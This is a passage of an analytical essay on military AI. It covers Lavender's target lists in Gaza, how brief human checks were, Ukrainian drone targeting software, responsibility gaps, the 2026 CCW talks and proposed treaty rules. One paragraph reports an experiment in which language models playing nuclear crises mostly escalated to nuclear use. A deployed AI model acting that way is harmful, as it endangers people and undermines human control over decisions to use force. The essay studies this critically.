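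At these rates, about 100 of every 1,000 recommendations would be wrong, and one officer could review all 1,000 in just over five and a half hours. Spending ten minutes on each would take 167 hours, or about a month of working days. In twenty seconds, an officer who sees only a name and a score also has almost no chance of catching the kind of mistakes Lavender made. It flagged some people because they shared a name or a WhatsApp group with a militant. It also treated frequent changes of phone as suspicious, though people displaced by the bombing were picking up whatever phones they could find.

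These figures are contested. Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect" and think the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the Israeli army describes its tools as aids to managing intelligence. RUSI suggests that if the checks were so brief, the likely causes were automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tired analysts. Only automation bias involves trusting machines, since pressure and fatigue would also make an officer rush through a list compiled by a colleague.

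Two recent experiments give some reason to doubt that automation bias was the main cause. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt a real targeting system and tested its effect on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed this gap, and the experiment found no automation bias.

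Kahn and colleagues found that people sometimes followed wrong advice from an AI, but not often. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 young people from the general public to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones in seven or ten seconds. Participants then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. Those percentages understate the problem because they count trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, according to the paper's statistical model. The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, but that figure appears to include those who were right from the start and had nothing to change.

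Neither experiment reproduces the conditions in Gaza. The cadets formed their own opinion before they heard the machine's, which an officer given a name by Lavender could hardly do. Nobody in either study had a commander demanding more targets or had just lost friends in an attack. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde stress the pressure to retaliate after 7 October 2023. In a comment under Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a reader reports from the Israeli paper's tables that vengeful participants approved more strikes, which hints that such feelings matter.

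The experiments suggest that rubber-stamping depends heavily on what commanders ask for, and less on a general human tendency to trust computers than de Roucy-Rochegonde implies. They don't weaken her concern about scale, which worries Shereshevsky more than rubber-stamping does. He argues that if human analysts find a hundred lawful targets in a year and software finds fifty a day, an army can destroy far more even if people review every strike carefully. He presents this as theory, without measurements, but it is very close to Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde's conclusion that AI lets armies target more people, faster and at lower cost.

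De Roucy-Rochegonde also cites a newer case, the American and Israeli campaign in Iran in early 2026, in which forces using Maven struck more than 900 targets in twelve hours. On the campaign's first day, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Amnesty International blamed outdated intelligence, which no AI program had flagged. De Roucy-Rochegonde thinks trust in the machine had replaced verification. She may be right, but an officer who carefully checked the target against the same outdated file would also have approved it.

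### Who looks at the target in Ukraine

Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde conclude that experience "both in Ukraine and Gaza" tends to show that a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control. They give no example from Ukraine of a hurried or careless human check. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly fills that gap, though the kind of check it describes is rather different.

In December 2025, Borges (2025) relayed an analysis by the German newspaper *Bild* of strike videos from the Azov corps, filmed near Pokrovsk. The software draws green boxes around possible targets and purple ones around those it has already recognised. When the operator approves an attack with the cursor, the box turns red. The corps chose which videos to publish, so they do not show how often operators make mistakes. They do show that the operator sees a live picture of whatever is in the box, so a person can recognise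 a tractor that the software has boxed.

That is very different from a probability that somebody belongs to Hamas. The software's opacity matters much less when the operator can check its answer by looking. Being able to check also makes poor software more tolerable. In October 2025 RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine’s DELTA AI becomes a digital weapon* gave the accuracy of DELTA's equipment recognition as up to 70%, with an average detection time of 2.2 seconds. The defence minister of the time did not explain what the percentage measured. If it means that three boxes in ten are wrong, DELTA errs more often than Lavender reportedly did, but a person has a fair chance of spotting its mistakes.

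Kateryna Bondar told GZERO Media that software had once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Someone noticed the error and nobody died, but the developers concluded that they could not leave the final decision to a machine. She describes the human check as a safety measure more than an ethical principle. This makes it more believable. Unlike the Israeli officers who reviewed names from Gaza, Ukrainian units have a selfish reason to look carefully, since the next person the software flags could be one of their own.

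Official statements support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. In *Artificial intelligence in headquarters* (2025), published by the army's own news outlet, ArmyInform, an expert said that these systems are always designed to keep a human as "a kind of chief arbiter". Tsvok, a Ukrainian official responsible for military AI, told AP in April 2026 that the aim was efficiency, not "100% autonomy". Israel also had a human approve each target.

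*Human vs machine*, published by The Cipher Brief, reports that Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Humans still validate the targets, but the article warns that such volumes can overwhelm their oversight. Each person's workload may be manageable, because many operators share it. DELTA recorded over 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026, nearly 47,000 a week, so unless Avengers now identifies far more targets, soldiers must find most of theirs without it.

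Ukraine's ministry rewards drone teams for strikes that DELTA confirms, and the monthly total nearly doubled between January and June 2026. Because confirmation comes after the attack, it can expose a false report of success but cannot protect anyone the operator misidentified.

Public accounts don't include how long Ukrainian operators look at a target before approving it, or how often they refuse. These two figures would settle much of the question of how much of a check the operators provide, and the ministry might be able to work them out from DELTA's video and strike reports. That would be harder with drones that attack without a link to an operator, since they may leave no video or operator logs, according to Small Wars Journal.

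The inference from Gaza therefore holds for only part of Ukraine's targeting. It is weak for a drone pilot who can see the vehicle, but stronger for headquarters that plan deep strikes from fused intelligence. An officer there may see a summary and a set of coordinates, and Palantir's tools are now in use at that level. The pilot's advantage may also shrink as the software becomes more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. An operator has to keep checking when three in ten of the software's boxes are wrong, but may stop after a month without an error.

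### The person who wages war

De Roucy-Rochegonde builds her largest claim on this weakening of judgment. She starts from the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that war's character, the forms it takes, changes with every age, while its nature does not. By nature he meant that war is violent, that it continues politics by other means, and that accidents and confusion always upset its plans. Hardly anyone denies that AI changes war's character. She argues that it also changes its nature, because war is an act of human will and AI changes the human. The soldier she describes gains power but loses judgment, and ends up approving whatever a system proposes.

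De Roucy-Rochegonde bases part of her argument on psychology. People who rely on a machine for memory or navigation tend to lose the skill, an effect known as *cognitive offloading*. Regular GPS users, for example, make less use of the part of the brain that handles spatial memory. She extends this to combat without citing a study of soldiers. She also cites research suggesting that people kill more easily at a distance, and that a screen acts as a "moral buffer" between them and the victim.

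That second argument does not fit Ukraine well. An FPV pilot may sit kilometres away but watches the target on screen until impact, seeing far more of the victim than a howitzer gunner does. Software that guides the drone over the last few hundred metres could reverse this, particularly if the pilot turns to the next drone before the first one hits.

De Roucy-Rochegonde presents the opposing view fairly but rejects it. On this view, the decision to use force remains human, because AI helps to collect, analyse and rank information but plays no part in the political choice to fight. Every major weapon since the bow has moved fighters further from their targets, and people greeted gunpowder, aircraft and the atomic bomb with predictions that war as they knew it was over. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* goes further, predicting that AI will increase the need for human judgment. Military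 problems are usually ambiguous and reliable data scarce, so people still have to choose what data to collect, what to predict and how to act on the predictions.

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde and her opponents are partly talking about different decisions. Her opponents mean the decision to wage war, and the evidence from Ukraine fully supports them on that, since software made neither the decision to invade in February 2022 nor Kyiv's decision to resist. She is concerned with the thousands of smaller decisions about whom to attack. Her case is more serious there, but there is little evidence from Ukraine, and nobody has compared the judgment of Ukrainian officers before and after they began working with these systems.

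Her standard is also very loose. Radio and the general staff also changed the people who waged war, and if each such change altered war's nature, that nature has changed many times and Clausewitz's distinction is of little use. She needs a threshold, and her remark about the veto suggests placing it where a person can no longer refuse a target for reasons of their own. Ukrainian drone operators have apparently not reached that point, since a human recognised in time the soldier whom the software had mistaken for a Russian. That error was visible, but an officer approving a deep strike on a wrongly labelled warehouse would have to find the mistake in a file.

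## What the war implies for rules on autonomous weapons

Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde argue that military AI urgently needs regulation, partly because an army can require a human to approve every attack and still hit whatever its software suggests. Their other reasons concern how practices spread from one war to the next. Ukraine and Israel both describe their wars as struggles for survival, and a state that sees its war that way feels entitled to put ethical doubts aside. Its actions then set a precedent that states or armed groups with worse intentions can follow. The equipment is also getting cheaper, so more of them can afford it.

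The argument about survival fits Ukraine less well than one might expect. Despite Russia's invasion, the Ukrainian defence ministry insists that a human decides on each strike, and the company behind the Bumblebee chose not to let the drone pick its own targets. The alleged test near Chasiv Yar would be an exception, if Kokhanovskyy's account is true. Ukraine could also set a precedent for restraint. If its army holds the front under this much pressure while people still choose the targets, a state at peace will find it harder to claim that the practice is unworkable.

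### Drones in more hands

According to de Roucy-Rochegonde's 2026 article, 10 non-state armed groups had access to armed drones in 2010. In 2025, 469 groups used them in attacks, 58 of them for the first time. These groups operated in 17 countries, an average of nearly 28 per country, so many must be local militias rather than organisations with engineers and laboratories.

She presents this as the uncontrolled spread of AI-enhanced weapons, but the figures cover drones with or without AI, so a militia that flies an ordinary quadcopter by radio counts the same as one whose drones have target-recognition software. Her other example is Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. In July 2026 a Cambridge research programme reported that the group was using AI systematically, for everything from propaganda to making explosives. These uses are alarming, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would not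 affect them.

According to the figures, hundreds of armed groups already own drones. Guidance software costs almost nothing to copy, so a group that gets hold of it could add it to drones it already flies. The 2024 article treats this as a future danger, which seems about right. It is also a drawback of the equalization strategy, since cheap technology can help an armed group against a government too. Armed groups do not sign treaties, so a treaty could at most oblige states to stop supplying them and to control what their own companies sell.

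### Who answers for the school in Minab

In 2026 de Roucy-Rochegonde adds an argument from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wrote in 2007 that autonomous systems create *responsibility gaps*, in which a system does harm and no identifiable person can fully answer for it. She applies this to the strike on the school in Minab. She asks whether responsibility lies with the operator who authorised the strike, the engineer who trained the model, whoever supplied the outdated data, or the algorithm that proposed the target, which no court can try. She concludes that responsibility is missing altogether rather than diluted.

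The philosopher Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo de Calabre, interviewed by Legros (2026) in *L'usage d'armes létales pilotées par l'IA*, argues that a machine cannot be at fault and does not "decide" to fire. In her view, responsibility follows the chain of human decisions, from the company that designed the program, through the commanders, to the politicians who chose to adopt it. She worries that the people at the end of the chain will take the blame for everyone else.

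Ruffo de Calabre has the stronger argument about Minab. By de Roucy-Rochegonde's own account, a person authorised the strike, and other people had let the file go out of date. But even when it is clear who should answer for a strike, a court may find that nobody committed a crime if each person in the chain made only a small mistake. This problem is older than AI, because armies were already bombing the wrong buildings as a result of out-of-date files.

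Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap is more convincing when a drone chooses its own target and attacks something nobody could have foreseen. But even in Kokhanovskyy's story, somebody set the area and switched on "Terminator mode". If a farmer had been hit there, investigators would have known whom to question first. States could narrow the gap by requiring armies to name the person responsible for each attack before it begins.

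### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The campaign for rules on autonomous weapons began in 2012, when non-governmental organisations formed the coalition Stop Killer Robots. The UN Human Rights Council took up the question, followed by the parties to the CCW, who decided in 2016 to create a group of governmental experts. In November 2018, as Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde recall, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to ban these weapons as "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He later set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

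The CCW's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November 2026, was to decide whether to open negotiations on an international instrument, according to Ifri's *« Robots tueurs »* (2026), an editorial on the balance of forces before the meeting. The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Most participants wanted binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report published by The News International,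 *'Killer robots'* (2026). Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. Delegates then argued for hours over a few words.

The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, announced that the parties had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. He told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

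Loupia (2026), in *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité*, blames Moscow and warns that these weapons will escape all international rules for at least two more years. Both points go a little too far. The United States and Israel did not want binding rules either, and humanitarian law, including the duty to tell civilians from fighters, already applies to every weapon. States could still make the instrument binding in 2028, but the consensus rule remains, so Russia will be able to object to the final text as it did to this one.

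Both powers have programmes to protect. De Roucy-Rochegonde mentions Replicator, the 2023 American plan to field thousands of autonomous systems, and the Marker combat robots that Russia is testing in Ukraine. France, her own country, has similar ambitions. Its army is due to have its first robotic combat unit by the summer of 2027, with about fifteen ground robots and sixty drones able to carry out missions with full autonomy.

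In a position paper of August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called urgently for binding rules to stop the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons. Its aim was narrower than the campaign's slogans suggest, because it did not seek to ban all autonomous weapons. It argued that a decade of expert talks had already laid the foundations for such rules. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them.

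De Roucy-Rochegonde's two main articles came out before this agreement, but in the 2024 article she and Férey called for "urgent regulation". By that standard, two more years of talks with no promise of binding rules is a poor result, especially when a start-up needs only a few months to develop a new capability. Any text that describes particular machines will probably be out of date by 2028, but one that says which decisions a person must make could last longer because it would also apply to new machines.

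### Rules that only some armies obey

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to try a process outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s, and produced a treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Ukraine joined the treaty, but Russia did not and later laid mines across much of Ukraine. In July 2025, Kyiv suspended its participation. This example is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a majority of states can adopt rules first and the major powers will follow.

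The objection that a treaty binds only those who obey it is an old one. In her history of weapons that kill from a distance, de Roucy-Rochegonde mentions that a church council tried to ban the crossbow in 1139 as hateful to God. Armies kept using it for centuries. Neither she nor Férey answers the objection in the two articles, and the later one strengthens it. She writes there that in a race for speed, whoever takes the time to consult a human puts themselves in a weak position. If so, a state that keeps the rule is at a disadvantage every time the other side breaks it.

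Her argument about speed can also support a treaty. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to write to each other and back down. She fears that two automated forces would leave their leaders minutes or seconds. Neither side can safely slow down alone, but both would gain if they slowed down together, which states usually arrange by agreement.

As evidence of this danger, she cites an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who had three advanced language models play out 21 nuclear crises. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, and after an enemy strike the models tried to de-escalate only 18% of the time. The experiment is relevant to whether a language model should have a president's powers, but it is weak evidence about battlefield drones, because one more strike on a truck is unlikely to start a nuclear war.

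Even a state that wanted to keep an agreement on autonomous weapons would struggle to check that the other side was keeping it. A drone that picks its own targets could have the same motors, camera and explosive as one that waits for an operator to pick them. The difference is in the software, which an army could change soon after an inspection.

A treaty might work better on manufacturers. The ICRC argues that clear rules would spare designers expensive changes later, reduce their legal risks and encourage common standards. This makes sense for companies in countries that enforce their laws. But many of the countries that arm Ukraine are in that group, so the treaty could restrain Ukraine's suppliers more than Russia's.

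The harder objection is that an invaded country may need autonomous weapons to survive. In her 2022 study, de Rochegonde accepted that military need pushes armies to adopt autonomous functions as fast as they can. The 2024 article comes closest to a reply in its passage on precedents. The passage explains why the rest of the world should want Ukraine to hold back, but it gives a Ukrainian commander who has run out of pilots rather little reason to do so. Whether a treaty would be too restrictive for that commander depends on what it forbids.

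### Two rules and a jammer

One possible rule would require a constant link between the weapon and a person who can call off the attack. Another would require a person to choose the target before the machine takes over. Each treats the situations at the Ukrainian front differently:

| What happens | Constant link | Person chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers a fibre-optic drone into a truck | Legal | Legal |
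| A pilot marks a truck and loses the link 300 metres away; the drone finishes the attack | Illegal | Legal |
| The link fails before the pilot has seen a target; the drone finds one and attacks | Illegal | Illegal |
| A soldier sends a drone to destroy everything in an area | Illegal | Illegal, unless an area counts as a target |
| An officer approves a name on a list after twenty seconds; a pilot attacks | Legal | Legal |

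Requiring a constant link would be safer in one respect, because the pilot could still call off the attack at the last moment. But it would also make it illegal for a drone to continue after Russian jamming cut the signal, so Ukraine would have to abandon an attack that a person had already judged and ordered. Russia could obey the rule easily because it produces fibre-optic drones in large numbers. The rule would also outlaw anti-tank missiles such as the American Javelin, which steers itself once the gunner has locked on and which few people regard as a killer robot.

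Persuading Ukraine to accept this would be very hard, since most of its AI guidance is meant to finish attacks after the link breaks.

The second rule would allow nearly everything Ukraine says it is doing, including its Shahed interceptors. It also fits the distinction Ruffo de Calabre draws in the interview with Legros. She welcomes automation that improves piloting or terrain recognition, since it can make civilians safer, but regards letting a machine decide when to open fire as a moral red line.

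A rule requiring a person to choose the target before launch would suit an attack on a bridge or a fuel depot but not most FPV flights, because the pilot usually takes off first and then looks for a target. Requiring the choice before the drone starts to act alone gives the same protection and lets the pilot use the camera to find one.

The choice of target also has to be recent. When a drone guides itself over only the last 300 metres, the pilot's judgment is seconds old. A long-range drone may fly for hours without contact, and by the time it arrives, a bus could be standing where its operator saw an army truck. The rule would need a time limit for targets that can move. A strike on a depot can come longer after the choice, although civilians may have entered the depot in the meantime.

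Swarms raise a similar difficulty. If an operator approves eight vehicles and the drones divide these among themselves, a person has chosen every target, even if the drones later swap targets. But if the drones find and attack a ninth vehicle, no person has chosen that target. And if a drone loses its marked target and hits something else, the army has still followed the rule but may have killed the wrong people. Ukraine would therefore need to test how often its drones lose the right target, as well as how often they hit something.

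Under this rule, Ukraine would have to give up the attacks in the third row of the table, and it could not use drones that pick their own targets to make up for a shortage of pilots. On the evidence up to the end of 2025, Ukraine could bear this, since human operators already controlled its lethal decisions. If its shortage of soldiers gets much worse, the rule will be harder to bear.

### A list is not a weapon

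The last row of the table is the most awkward for Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde. Their evidence that human control fails comes mostly from Lavender, which produces names of potential targets but does not fire weapons. An officer approves the names, and someone else carries out the attacks with ordinary bombs. A treaty on autonomous weapons alone could therefore take full effect without restricting Maven or Lavender, the system that best supports their case for regulation.

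Numerama's *Robots tueurs autonomes* (2026) points out that armies already use autonomy at every stage, from observing and identifying targets to selecting and striking them. The agreement of 21 November covers lethal autonomous weapon systems. Thöni expects a decision within the next two years on which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows but states can regulate. This approach leaves little obvious room for a program that only makes recommendations.

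The gap has practical causes. Nobody has a good definition that would cover Lavender but not an ordinary police database that sorts people by suspicion, and armies keep both kinds of system secret. States that refused binding rules on drones, which they display at arms fairs, are unlikely to open their intelligence software to inspection.

It may be easier to regulate what people must do before they approve a target. In the interview with Legros, Ruffo de Calabre argues that people must check the data long before the final veto and be trained in how the algorithm works so that they can recognise its mistakes. These duties would apply to a headquarters planning a deep strike as well as to a drone crew, whether or not the software counted as a weapon.

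Such rules would not be entirely new, because humanitarian law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. States could spell out what this means when a machine has proposed the target. They might require the officer to see the underlying evidence, not just a score, and the army to record how long each check took and how often officers rejected the target. A minimum time per target would be the simplest rule to write but also the easiest to evade, since an officer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.
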